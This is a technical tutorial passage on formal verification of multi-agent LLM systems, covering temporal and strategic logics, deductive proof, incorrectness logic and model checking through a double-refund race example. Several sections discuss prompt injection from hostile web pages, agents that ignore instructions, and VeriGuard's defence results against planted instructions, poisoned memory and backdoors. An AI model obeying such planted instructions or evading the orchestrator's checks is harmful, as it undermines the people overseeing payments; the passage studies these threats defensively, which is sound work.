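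In a finite model, a strong cyclic plan satisfies AF under the fairness assumption that no outcome that keeps being possible is skipped forever. An execution that never reached the goal would visit some state infinitely often, and a path leads from that state to the goal. Under fairness, the execution would take the first step of that path infinitely often, then the second, and so on until it reached the goal, a contradiction.

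Whether assuming fairness is reasonable depends on who controls the outcome. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) matches strong planning to adversarial outcomes and strong cyclic planning to fair ones, and lets a designer combine the two assumptions in one problem. A payment service might count as fair when ordinary traffic makes it busy, but should not when an attacker is flooding it with requests.

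Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, describe the plans as games in which a hostile player and a friendly player take turns choosing outcomes. A strong plan must succeed when the hostile player makes every choice, and a weak plan when the friendly player does. A strong cyclic plan must succeed when the hostile player chooses for any finite number of steps and the friendly player makes every choice after that. Pistore and Vardi proved that, however often the players alternate, there are only eight distinct grades of plan for LTL goals in general, and only these three when the goal is to reach a state.

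All three are about reaching a goal, and none limits what happens on the way. For example, an agent that retries a payment after the reply is lost still reaches "paid", even though it has paid twice.

### Strategies and coalitions

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) puts the division of control into the formula. Its models, called concurrent game structures, have a set of players. At each step every player chooses a move, and the combination of moves determines the next state. In place of A and E, ATL has a quantifier for each group of players, or coalition, C:

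φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U φ)

A strategy gives a player's next move for every possible history. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true if the members of C have strategies that guarantee ψ in every resulting execution, whatever the other players do. CTL's quantifier E corresponds to the coalition of all players, who can together pick any path, and A corresponds to the empty coalition, which controls nothing.

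AG(payments ≤ 1) fails in the refund example because it must hold even if the scheduler acts as an opponent. Suppose instead that the shop writes the orchestrator, which at each step picks an agent that still has something to do. Then ⟨⟨orchestrator⟩⟩G(payments ≤ 1) is true, because the orchestrator can let A read, pay and write before B reads anything.

This strategy relies on agents that follow their instructions. The verdicts change if a model can ignore what it reads:

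| What the agents and the orchestrator can do | ⟨⟨orchestrator⟩⟩G(payments ≤ 1) | ⟨⟨orchestrator⟩⟩F(payments ≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents follow the procedure; the orchestrator picks the order | true | true |
| Agents may pay or stop, whatever they read; the orchestrator picks the order | false | false |
| As in the row above, but the orchestrator can also reject a payment | true | false |

Controlling which agent acts next helps little when the agents are unreliable, but the power to reject their calls guarantees the safety property whatever they do. Rejecting calls can't make an agent pay, so the shop also needs a fallback, such as ordinary code that pays any order still unpaid once both agents have stopped.

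A checker evaluates ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F goal by working backwards from the goal states. It repeatedly adds every state from which C has moves that lead into the set whatever the others choose, until there are no more to add. For the goal "finished with one payment" and agents that follow the procedure, the starting state is added, but the state in which both agents have read "owed" is not. The computation also produces the strategy, since in each added state the coalition can pick a move towards a state that was added earlier. An engineer could build the orchestrator's scheduling rule from this strategy.

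Checking ATL takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, as for CTL. But the transitions include every combination of moves, so ten agents with three moves each give 59,049 combinations in one state. ATL also allows only one temporal operator after each coalition quantifier, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F q might both be true but depend on incompatible strategies. ATL* can require one strategy for both, but checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential.

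Two systems with the same possible executions can satisfy different ATL properties. Alur and colleagues give an example in which one process updates x while the environment sets y. If the environment sees the new value of x before it chooses, it can keep x and y equal forever. If it has to choose at the same moment, it can't guarantee this, although the same executions are possible in both versions. Logs from the two systems could be identical, so an engineer has to learn from the design which component moves first and what each one sees.

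### Agents that see only their own context

The definition so far lets each player's strategy depend on the whole state. But a language-model agent sees only its instructions, its messages and the results of its own tool calls. It doesn't see another agent's context or a payment still in progress. Its strategy must therefore give the same move in any two situations that look the same to it. Theorists call this limited view imperfect, or incomplete, information.

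Suppose a case goes to A alone, to B alone or to both, and each agent reads the record once and then either pays or stops. If each agent sees only its own context, no pair of strategies guarantees exactly one payment. When A reads "owed", it can't tell whether B also has the case, so it has to pay because it might be the only agent that does. The same is true of B. If both have the case and both read the record before either writes to it, the customer receives two payments. If the agents could see who had the case, a simple rule would guarantee exactly one payment: A pays whenever it has the case, and B pays only if A doesn't have it.

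A direct argument settles small cases like this, but no general method exists. Alur and colleagues report that checking ATL is undecidable for cooperating players with incomplete information, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. They relied on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) later gave a formal proof by encoding Turing machines as games. If every coalition in the formula has only one member, the problem is decidable but EXPTIME-complete.

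The undecidability result assumes that players can remember everything they have observed. In *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, Vester (2013) shows that the problem is decidable if memory has a fixed bound, and that ATL* model checking is then PSPACE-complete. If memory must be finite but can be any size, the problem remains undecidable for three or more players.

A context window is a fixed bound, so the problem is decidable for an agent without outside storage. This is of limited practical help, because a window of only 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible contents, and many agents do have outside storage, such as notes in files. A more practical response is to give the decision to one orchestrator that sees every payment. The system to be checked then has a single player with complete information, so the linear-time algorithm applies.

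### Recent work with language models

Published work has begun to connect these logics to language models, though mostly in limited ways. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentVerify, which represents the model as a nondeterministic component of a finite-state machine and uses CTL to reason about it. In such a setting, an AG formula treats the model's output as demonic.

In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) use language models to write the specifications. Two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements with matching ATL or ATL* formulas. On 218 held-out examples, the best small model trained on this data reached an accuracy of 0.84. GPT-5.4, a much larger model that has since been superseded, reached 0.86 with only a few worked examples in its prompt, a statistical tie. These scores are estimates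 because a model graded the outputs, and its grades matched those of human experts on 82% of the items the experts checked.

Untrained open models often misstated who controls the outcome by writing CTL quantifiers such as AF where a coalition belonged, which changes "these agents can bring it about" to "it happens regardless". All the systems did worse on sentences with two readings, where the two leading models scored 0.68 and 0.63, though on only 31 examples. "Every agent can ensure that the customer receives exactly one payment" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to each agent alone or to the agents as a coalition. If agents A and B both have the case and each may pay or stop, they can ensure exactly one payment together by agreeing that A pays and B stops, but neither can ensure it alone, because the other may make the same choice.

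Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to VITAMIN, a model checker for strategic logics that rejects malformed formulas but cannot detect when a well-formed formula misstates the requirement. At these error rates, VITAMIN would correctly check the wrong formula for roughly one requirement in six or seven, so someone has to read the formula before trusting the result.

A true ATL formula also establishes only that a strategy exists, and a model may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in auctions where bidding one's true valuation is the best policy whatever the others bid. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials, while the other did so in 3.3% of them, though its bids were usually close. A designer who includes a model in the coalition assumes that it will follow the required strategy, as the first model did.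 Coding the strategy into the orchestrator removes that assumption.

### Approvers, hostile pages and uncontrolled models

Some parties are neither opponents nor under the system's control. Suppose a manager must approve refunds above a certain amount, and the shop's software can't control the manager's answer. The orchestrator can block unapproved payments, so it has a strategy for enforcing the rule "no large refund without approval" even if the manager refuses or never replies. The code also needs to enforce the limit of one payment, because the manager might approve the same refund twice.

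No strategy guarantees that the customer eventually gets the money, because the manager can always refuse. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) has a similar case in which a robot must put something in a bin that a human can move before the robot finishes. The paper instead uses admissible strategies, which are those that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every behaviour that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. Asking the manager dominates never asking, because it succeeds whenever never asking would and also succeeds when the manager agrees.

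*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) shows the appeal of the related "best-effort" strategies, which always exist and are exactly the guaranteed strategies when any are available. They must also take advantage of cooperation. For example, once the manager has approved, a best-effort agent must complete the payment if it can then guarantee doing so. This is a weaker guarantee than AF(payments ≥ 1), so a shop that relies on it should not advertise the stronger one.

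A hostile web page is easier to classify because the attacker chooses the text. Whoever runs the server also sees the agent's request before answering, so the formal model should give the attacker the last move and make no fairness assumptions. Putting the language model in the orchestrator's coalition would assume that it resists every planted instruction. A safety guarantee that avoids this assumption must hold for any output the language model might produce after reading the page, so it has to come from limits on the tool calls. Progress is harder to guarantee because the page may never load, so the agent needs another source or a way to end the task without one.

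The language model is the hardest case, even without an attacker, because nobody chooses its samples to make the property hold or to make it fail. Apt and Olderog record the term "erratic" for such choices. For safety, it is sound to treat the model as an opponent, because if the orchestrator can prevent a second payment even on the worst possible output, it can do so with this model and with the vendor's next one. However, the orchestrator will then sometimes block harmless calls.

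Treating the model as hostile rules out any guarantee of progress, because such a model could produce nothing useful forever. The argument for assuming fairness instead depends on a state that recurs, but an agent's context grows with each failed attempt, so the model never faces quite the same state again. The record of earlier failures may also make the next one more likely. If every attempt starts with a fresh context, the state does recur, though an unlucky customer could still wait for any length of time. To promise that 99% of refunds arrive within a day, the shop has to know how likely the model's choices are, and neither A, E nor a coalition can express those probabilities.

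## Proving all-path and one-path properties from a program's rules

One way to establish a guarantee such as AG(payments ≤ 1) is a deductive proof, which derives it from the rules of the programming language. A single proof can cover infinitely many starting states and any number of agents.

The best-known method is Hoare logic, which reasons with triples {P} C {Q}. A triple means that if P is true before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Each language needs its own Hoare logic proof rules, such as one for assignments and another for loops. Many languages also have an operational semantics, a list of rules that turn one configuration (the code still to run and the contents of memory) into the next. Engineers can execute and test an operational semantics like an interpreter, so they have good reason to trust it. According to Ștefănescu and colleagues, writing a second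 set of rules for proofs and showing that the two agree can take years for a real language. Their reachability logic avoids this duplication by proving properties directly from the operational semantics.

### The one-path and all-path rules

Reachability logic describes sets of configurations with patterns. For example, the pattern

⟨x := x+1 || x := x+1, x ↦ m⟩

matches any configuration in which two parallel threads are each about to add 1 to x, and x currently holds some number m. An execution is complete if it is finite and cannot continue. For a semantics S and patterns φ and φ′, the two kinds of rule have these definitions:

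- φ ⇒∀ φ′ (all-path) holds if, whenever a configuration γ matches φ with values ρ for the pattern's variables, every complete execution from γ contains a configuration that matches φ′ with the same values ρ.
- φ ⇒∃ φ′ (one-path) holds if, for every such γ and ρ, either some execution from γ reaches a configuration that matches φ′ with the same ρ, or some execution from γ runs forever.

Using the same ρ on both sides lets φ′ refer back to the start, as in "x ends at m+2".

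Both definitions are weaker than they look. The all-path rule covers only executions that terminate. If an agent retries a busy payment service without limit, the rule "owed ⇒∀ paid" holds because every execution that ends has paid, but AF paid fails because the service could be busy forever. An agent that always loops forever satisfies an all-path rule with any φ′.

A one-path rule can hold just because one execution never ends. The retrying agent has such an execution, so "owed ⇒∃ paid twice" also holds, even if the agent can never pay twice. A one-path rule therefore guarantees EF φ′ only together with a proof that no execution from φ runs forever.

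A deadlock counts as a complete execution, since nothing more can happen. If agent B waits for a lock held by a crashed agent and has no step available, the all-path rule must hold for that execution too. If B instead keeps checking the lock in a loop, the execution is infinite and the rule does not apply to it.

Ștefănescu and colleagues describe an extension for systems meant to run indefinitely. It proves invariants, which are properties true in every reachable state, by checking them after each step of the proof. To show that this method is sound, its developers added an imaginary step from every state to a new end state, so that every finite beginning of an execution becomes a complete execution.

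### Step and Circularity

The proof system for all-path rules has eight proof rules. Most of them resemble ordinary logic. Transitivity, for instance, joins two stretches of execution, and Case Analysis splits an "or" into separate proofs. Nondeterminism is the business of Step, which derives φ ⇒∀ φ′ for a single step of execution from these premises:

φ → ⋁ ∃(variables of φₗ) φₗ, taken over all rules φₗ ⇒∃ φᵣ in S

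∃c (φ[c] ∧ φₗ[c]) ∧ φᵣ → φ′, for each rule φₗ ⇒∃ φᵣ in S

Here φ[c] means that configuration c matches φ. The first premise ensures that every configuration matching φ can take a step. The second ensures that every such step leads to a configuration matching φ′. Without the first premise, a deadlocked configuration would satisfy the second because it has no successors to check, and the proof system could wrongly prove that it leads to anything.

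Circularity handles loops and recursion by letting a proof assume its own goal, but only after the program has taken at least one step. This works for the same reason as mathematical induction. After the first step of an execution with n steps, only n−1 remain, so the proof uses the goal only for a shorter execution. Only an infinite execution could keep using the assumption forever, and the all-path rule covers only finite executions.

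One worked example is a loop that adds n, n−1, and so on down to 1 into a variable s. The goal is to prove that s ends at n(n+1)/2. The proof assumes, more generally, that when the counter has come down to n′ and s holds (n−n′)(n+n′+1)/2, the loop will finish with the right total. One pass adds n′ to s and lowers the counter to n′−1, which gives another instance of the same statement, so the assumption completes the proof. Unlike a test of a single value, this argument covers every n ≥ 0.

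### The racing increment

The program x := x+1 || x := x+1 has the same structure as the double refund, with an addition in place of the payment. Of its 20 possible orders, 18 leave x at m+1 and two leave it at m+2. The all-path rule is

⟨x := x+1 || x := x+1, x ↦ m⟩ ⇒∀ ∃n (⟨skip, x ↦ n⟩ ∧ (n = m+1 ∨ n = m+2))

where skip means that no code is left to run.

Ștefănescu and colleagues' proof establishes c ⇒∀ G for each reachable configuration c, where G is the right-hand side. Their diagram shows 21 such configurations. If the first thread has read m but not yet added 1, and the second thread hasn't started, then either the first thread adds next or the second thread reads. The Step rule derives that one of the two resulting configurations comes next, and the Case Analysis rule splits them so that each is proved separately. Different orders often lead to the same configuration, which the proof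 handles only once.

The result rules out any final value except m+1 and m+2, but it does not show that both can occur. The rule would still be true if G also allowed m+7. Showing that m+2 can occur requires a one-path proof, which here only has to follow an execution that runs the threads one after the other. This program always terminates, so the loophole for infinite executions doesn't matter.

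### Peterson's algorithm

Peterson's algorithm removes the race by letting only one thread at a time reach the increment. It uses two flags, f0 and f1, which start at 0, and a variable that records whose turn it is to wait:

| Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|
| f0 = 1 | f1 = 1 |
| turn = 1 | turn = 0 |
| while f1 = 1 and turn = 1, wait | while f0 = 1 and turn = 0, wait |
| x = x + 1 | x = x + 1 |
| f0 = 0 | f1 = 0 |

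Each thread raises its flag and then sets turn to let the other go first. If both threads arrive together, the later write to turn decides. For example, if turn ends at 0, thread 1 waits and thread 0 continues. The all-path rule now has a single final value:

⟨T0 || T1, f0 ↦ 0, f1 ↦ 0, x ↦ N⟩ ⇒∀ ∃t ⟨skip, f0 ↦ 0, f1 ↦ 0, x ↦ N+2, turn ↦ t⟩

As before, the proof has a part for each reachable configuration. But a waiting thread loops back to a configuration the proof has already visited, so plain exploration would never end. Circularity adds, as an assumption, the goal for each configuration with a thread inside a loop. When the proof reaches that configuration again, it uses the assumption and stops.

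If the two refund agents ran this protocol around their reading, paying and writing, the customer would receive one payment in every execution that ends. If one agent crashes between raising its flag and lowering it, the other waits in its loop forever, possibly before either has paid. The all-path rule still holds in that case because it covers only executions that end. The proof also assumes a semantics in which each thread sees the other's writes immediately. Many processors delay writes, so real implementations of Peterson's algorithm need extra instructions to keep the writes in order.

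### What the theorems cover and what K does

Ștefănescu and colleagues proved two theorems about the system. One is soundness, which means that every all-path rule with a derivation is true. They proved it once for all languages and wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

The other theorem, relative completeness, is the converse: every true all-path rule has a derivation. It assumes that the semantics has finitely many rules, that configurations can include the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, and that each configuration can be encoded as a distinct natural number. Real languages normally meet these conditions. The theorem is called "relative" because it also makes a much stronger assumption, an oracle that decides every first-order statement about configurations. The proof uses the encoding to turn "every complete execution from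 here reaches φ′" into one statement about numbers, then uses the oracle to decide whether it is true. No algorithm can replace the oracle, because truth in arithmetic is undecidable. A practical tool will therefore fail to prove some true properties, but only because it cannot decide some statements about data, since the proof system already has all the rules about execution it needs.

Their prototype is part of K, a framework in which people have defined the semantics of Java, Python, PHP and C, the last with more than 3,000 rules. The prototype takes a language's semantics and executes programs in that language with symbols in place of concrete values. At "if (b)" with b unknown, it follows both branches, recording b = true on one and b = false on the other. It uses Z3, an automatic solver for logical constraints, to discard impossible branches. Users supply rules for the program's loops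 and recursive functions, and the tool tries to prove them all together.

The proof system has two limits that matter for agent systems. It accepts only semantics whose rules have no premises, which excludes some common styles of definition. It also has no special support for proving each agent correct separately and combining the results. Ștefănescu and colleagues expect established techniques for concurrent programs to provide this support but leave this to future work.

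### Treating a model's reply as any valid value

Step needs one premise for each *rule* of the semantics, plus a check that some step is possible. Requiring a premise for each possible next configuration would be unworkable for a language model, which can give more replies than anyone could list. Ștefănescu and colleagues show why with a toy language whose single rule turns a positive whole number into any smaller one, down to 0. The pattern "any positive number" has no limit on its number of successors, yet Step handles it with two premises. They point out that thread pools of arbitrary size raise the same difficulty in real languages.

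The same technique could describe a call to a language model, although this is an application of the theory and not something they did. Suppose the orchestrator accepts replies only in a fixed format, or schema: an action, which is "pay" or "stop", and a whole-number amount. One rule then covers every call:

⟨ask, σ⟩ ∧ valid(r) ⇒∃ ⟨act(r), σ⟩

Here σ is the memory and r is the reply. Only the schema restricts r, so a proof must work for every valid reply.

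Now let the orchestrator handle act(r) in one indivisible step. If r is a request to pay and the record says "owed", it pays the amount on record and writes "refunded". Otherwise it does nothing. The invariant is

(record = owed ∧ payments = 0) ∨ (record = refunded ∧ payments = 1)

Asking the model changes neither part. A reply of "stop" changes nothing, and neither does "pay" when the record is marked "refunded". If the reply is "pay" and the record is marked "owed", payments go from 0 to 1 and the record changes in the same step. The invariant therefore holds after every step, for any number of agents, any sampling setting, and any instructions an attacker has planted. A finite-state search would have to fix the number of agents in advance or justify not fixing it.

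The proof applies to the real system only if the rules describe how that system behaves. A malformed reply needs a rule, such as one that turns it into "stop". If the payment service can move the money and then fail to answer, paying and writing are no longer one step, and the service itself must reject duplicates. The proof also can't guarantee progress, because "stop" is always a valid reply.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) comes close to this approach. It extends a programming language with a typed call to an agent, which returns either a value of the stated type or nothing. It treats the model behind the call as an arbitrary function from a prompt and a set of permitted definitions to a program, so guarantees cannot depend on the model behaving well. But a function always gives the same output for the same input, so this excludes a run in which an agent repeats a question word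 for word and receives "stop" the first time and "pay" the second. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't model this nondeterminism and suggests storing replies where determinism is necessary. *Lean4Agent* (2026) applies Hoare-style reasoning at a higher level, to the steps of an agent's workflow, and uses the failures it finds to revise the workflow.

### Incorrectness logic

An all-path proof can fail because the program is wrong or because the proof isn't clever enough. A developer with a warning from a verification tool may not know which. Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook and University College London, introduced incorrectness logic in 2020 to give bug reports a foundation of their own. Its triple reverses the direction of Hoare's:

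{P} C {Q}: every final state that C can reach from P satisfies Q.

[P] C [Q]: every state that satisfies Q is a final state that C can reach from some state in P.

Hoare's Q may include states the program cannot reach, but O'Hearn's Q must contain only reachable states, though it may leave some out. The lecture course *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) gives an example that starts with y = 0 and runs "if x is even, set y to 42". O'Hearn's triple with result [y = 42] is false because the result includes the state x = 1, y = 42, which the program cannot reach. The triple with result [y = 42 and x is even] is true.

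For the two refund agents, the triple

[record = owed ∧ payments = 0] A || B [record = refunded ∧ payments = 2]

is true, and it refutes the Hoare triple that promises at most one payment. Bruni and Gori call this inference the principle of denial. The proof needs only the one bad order of steps and can ignore the other executions. A proof about a loop can likewise stop after a few rounds. O'Hearn also proved a completeness theorem, again with an oracle for the logical implications. Several tools in industrial use rest on under-approximation of this kind, including RacerD, which looks for data races in Java, according to *A General Approach to Under-approximate Reasoning about Concurrent Programs*.

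A one-path rule must hold from every state that matches φ, whereas an incorrectness triple requires only that each result be reachable from some starting state. The triple therefore proves that a bug is real without identifying which inputs trigger it. Unlike the one-path rule, it cannot hold merely because an execution is infinite.

### Outcome logic

Some requirements combine all-path and one-path guarantees. Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva (2023), in *Outcome Logic*, use the example of a function that shuffles a list. It should return only rearrangements of the list, and every rearrangement should be possible. A Hoare triple can express the first condition, and an incorrectness triple can express the second.

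Outcome logic expresses both at once by describing the whole set of outcomes. In the version for nondeterministic programs, a set S satisfies a plain condition P if S is not empty and all its members satisfy P. A new connective, ⊕, divides the set:

S satisfies P ⊕ Q if S = S₁ ∪ S₂, where S₁ satisfies P and S₂ satisfies Q.

Since neither part may be empty, both outcomes must occur, and since the parts make up all of S, nothing else may. To describe a bug without listing the harmless outcomes, one writes P ⊕ ⊤, where ⊤ allows anything. Their programming language has nondeterministic choice but no parallel threads. It can still express the racing increment as a choice among the 20 orders. The logics then give these verdicts on the final value of x:

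| Kind of statement | m+2 | m+1 or m+2 | m+1, m+2 or m+7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-path rule | false | true | true |
| One-path rule | true | true | true |
| Incorrectness triple | true | true | false |
| Outcome triple, values joined by ⊕ | false | true | false |

Only the outcome triple specifies the exact set of results. Zilberstein and colleagues also proved that outcome logic can disprove any of its own false triples. If a program always terminates, a specification that lists several outcomes is false when, from some starting condition, either a listed outcome never occurs or an unlisted one sometimes does. Incorrectness logic can express only the second kind of failure. Suppose a support agent should be able either to approve a claim or to pass it to a person, and a code change makes passing it on impossible. No single run looks wrong, but the specification "approved ⊕ passed on" is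 now false.

A later paper with the same main title, *Outcome Logic* (2024), compares this approach with other attempts to unite the two directions. Some of those attempts require exact descriptions, so their proofs can't leave out paths that are irrelevant to a bug.

### Bug reports with proofs attached

Language models now produce many bug reports, and a good number are false alarms. Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) propose requiring models to attach a proof to each report. Their incorrectness logic for concurrent programs, *Mizzle*, covers a large part of OCaml, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks the proofs. The logic is angelic in the sense of the previous section because the prover picks which thread moves next, and one failing order is enough to prove the bug.

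Their main example is a shared stack. To add an item, a thread reads the current list, builds a longer one and installs it if the list hasn't changed. The faulty version compares the current list with a fresh reading instead of the original one, so it can miss another thread's change and overwrite it. On an ordinary eight-core machine, a test program often had to run more than a thousand times before the failure appeared. The proof follows the order of steps that causes the failure, so it works however rarely that order occurs.

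Moine and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of faulty programs to certify, three times each, and it succeeded in every run:

| Kind of bug | Programs | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory race | 34 | $0.43 | $1.00 |
| Faulty shared data structure | 23 | $0.71 | $1.10 |

For comparison, ThreadSanitizer, which looks for races while a program runs, found 31 of the 34 races in 100 runs of each program. It missed one because the two conflicting steps happened to run one after the other under the library's default settings. The Mizzle proof used the library's specification, which allows other settings.

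The instructions told the model that each program had a bug, and most of the bugs in the data structures were simple and inserted for the test. These figures therefore apply to proving a suspected bug, not to finding one. In a separate exercise, an agent found and certified two previously unknown bugs in Saturn, an OCaml library of concurrent data structures.

Proofs of correctness now take less human work too. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent the lemmas of Iris, the demanding framework for proofs about concurrent programs on which Mizzle is built. The agent proved every lemma in the target set without help from a Coq expert. The labour of writing proofs has long been the main practical objection to deductive verification, and results like this weaken that objection considerably, although people still have to choose the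 right statement to prove.

### Proving the policy code of an agent

VeriGuard, a system from Google, applies deductive checking to a small but important part of an agent system: the function that decides whether an action is allowed. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start with a request in English, such as a ban on emailing outside the company. A language model writes a policy function in Python, along with the conditions that should hold before and after it runs. The system then settles ambiguities, by asking the user or by choosing the likeliest reading, and runs automatically generated tests. Finally, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove the Hoare triple

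{C_pre} p {C_post}

where p is the policy function. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model, which revises the code or the conditions. Once the agent is running, another call to a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data, and the function then allows or rejects the action.

Miculicich and colleagues tested the system on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents with planted instructions, poisoned memory and hidden backdoors. They compared it with a guardrail in which a language model judges each action directly, with no policy code and no proof. Both defences reduced successful attacks to 0% on average, but VeriGuard let the agents finish more of their tasks:

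| Model | Attacks that succeed with no defence | Tasks completed with no defence | Tasks completed with guardrail | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard made the right decision every time on a benchmark of access to intensive-care databases. On a second benchmark, with rules for web agents, it was right in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases, slightly behind the best competing system at 98.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

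The experiments provide little evidence about the value of the proof itself. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate fell from 53.5% to about 10% with the generated policy alone, and tests brought it to zero before the formal proof was added. The argument for the proof is that it also covers inputs the benchmark doesn't contain.

The response to a violation mattered more. When the system only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks still succeeded, because the agent could carry on regardless. Also blocking the offending tool call reduced this to zero without reducing the number of completed tasks.

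The proof also doesn't cover writing the conditions or extracting the arguments. A language model writes the conditions from English, so a user has to check that they express the intended policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists this translation among the field's open problems. Another model extracts the arguments, and if it extracts £50 from a request for a £500 refund, the function will approve the wrong amount even though it applies the conditions correctly.

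The Hoare triple also covers only one call to the function at a time. Suppose the shop's policy allows a refund only when the record is marked "owed", and Nagini proves that the function follows this policy. Agents A and B can still both request approval before either has paid. The function correctly approves both requests, and the customer receives two payments. To prevent this, the approval, the payment and the update to the record have to form a single step, or the proof has to cover both agents running together.

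## Searching every execution of a finite model

A deductive proof needs a person or program to find the argument. If a system has finitely many states, a model checker can instead visit every state and check whether the property holds. Someone still has to supply the model, and this is most of the difficulty with agent systems.

### Working backwards through the refund example

Each state of the refund system can be written as a pair of positions, agent A's and then agent B's. An agent is at 0 before it reads the record, at 1 once it has read "owed", at 2 once it has paid and at 3 once it has written "refunded". An agent at S has read "refunded" and stopped. In (2, 0), for example, A has paid and B has not yet read the record. The pair determines the rest of the state, because the number of payments is the number of agents at 2 or 3, and the record is "refunded" if either agent is at 3.

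The agents can reach all 16 pairs of positions from 0 to 3, plus (3, S) and (S, 3), which makes 18 states. Four of these have a double payment. To find every state from which a double payment is possible, the CTL algorithm labels those four with EF(payments = 2). It then labels each state that has a step into a labelled state, and repeats this until it finds no more:

| Round | States labelled | Total so far |
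|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3) | 4 |
| 1 | (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) | 8 |
| 2 | (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 0) | 11 |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 13 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 14 |

The starting state, (0, 0), receives the label in round 4, so AG(payments ≤ 1) is false. The round number is also the minimum number of steps to a double payment, so the shortest counterexample has four steps, in which both agents read and then both pay. In the four states that never receive the label, one agent has finished before the other reads.

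A second search finds the states from which a double payment is unavoidable, which satisfy AF(payments = 2). *Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007) rewrites every CTL formula with a few basic operators, so AF p becomes ¬EG ¬p. The algorithm first finds the states from which some execution never makes a double payment. It sets aside the four bad states and looks for cycles among the other 14. A finished execution repeats its last state, so the only cycles are at (3, S) and (S, 3). Working backwards from (S, 3) without entering a bad state gives (0, 3), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). With the mirror images, there are nine states from which a double payment can be avoided.

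Two payments are certain from the other nine states, which are exactly the states in which both agents have read "owed". To prevent a double payment, an orchestrator that relies on scheduling alone therefore has to act before the second agent reads "owed".

### The automaton method for LTL

LTL formulas describe whole executions, so a checker can't evaluate them by labelling states in this way. Holzmann describes the usual alternative in *Software Model Checking* and implements it in the Spin checker. The tool negates the formula and converts the result into an automaton that accepts exactly the executions that violate the requirement. It then combines this automaton with the model. Any execution that the model allows and the automaton accepts is a counterexample. If there are none, the requirement holds.

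A Büchi automaton handles infinite executions by accepting those that pass through an accepting state infinitely often, rather than by stopping in a final state. For G(payments ≤ 1), the negation is F(payments > 1), and two automaton states are enough: "no double payment yet" and "double payment seen". The second is accepting, and the automaton never leaves it. The checker explores pairs of a system state and an automaton state. The refund has 36 such pairs, of which 18 are reachable, and four of those 18 include "double payment seen".

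Checking a liveness requirement involves searching for loops. Suppose the requirement is F(payments ≥ 1) and the agent can keep calling a busy payment service forever. Clarke and Lerda describe a search in two layers. The first looks for accepting states, and each time it finds one, the second looks for a path from that state back to itself. In this example the second search finds such a path, and the counterexample is a loop in which the agent calls, receives "busy" and calls again. If the formula includes the fairness assumption about the service, the automaton rejects this loop and the requirement holds.

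In a finite model, the checker can detect that the agent has returned to exactly the same state and could therefore repeat the same steps forever. A log of a thousand busy replies could not have established this.

### Why states are fewer than executions

The refund system has 20 executions and 18 states, so searching states saves very little. With three agents, 1,428 executions pass through only 88 states. The gap widens quickly for longer tasks. Three agents with ten steps each have

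30! / (10! × 10! × 10!) ≈ 5.55 trillion

interleavings. But each agent has only 11 possible positions, from "not started" to "finished", so there are at most 11³ = 1,331 combinations. A checker that remembers where it has been explores the steps from each combination once. At a million per second, listing the interleavings would take 64 days, and visiting the combinations would take about a millisecond.

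The count of 1,331 combinations excludes data. If the agents also share ten yes-or-no facts, the number of states can be up to 1,024 times larger. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ten refund agents have 8,776,098 states. This growth is called the state explosion problem.

One remedy uses symmetry. The ten refund agents all follow the same procedure, so only the number that have paid matters. Counting the agents at each position reduces the 8.8 million states to 781. The reduction is valid only if the agents are interchangeable, so it doesn't apply to agents with different tools or instructions.

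Partial-order reduction uses the fact that the order of many steps doesn't matter. Two steps are independent if neither makes the other possible or impossible and both orders lead to the same state. When A edits its own notes and B edits its own, the checker can follow one order and skip the other. If all the steps of the three ten-step agents were private in this way, one path through 31 states would represent all 5.55 trillion interleavings. In the refund example, the two reads are independent, but A's write and B's read are not, and that pair causes the race.

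The method works only if the skipped orders do not affect the facts in the formula, the formula does not use X (because reordering changes which state comes next), and the search does not postpone one agent forever. The engineer also has to know which tool calls are independent. A refund tool and a loyalty-points tool may look unrelated but write to the same customer balance, and a checker that treats them as independent could skip the only order that causes an error.

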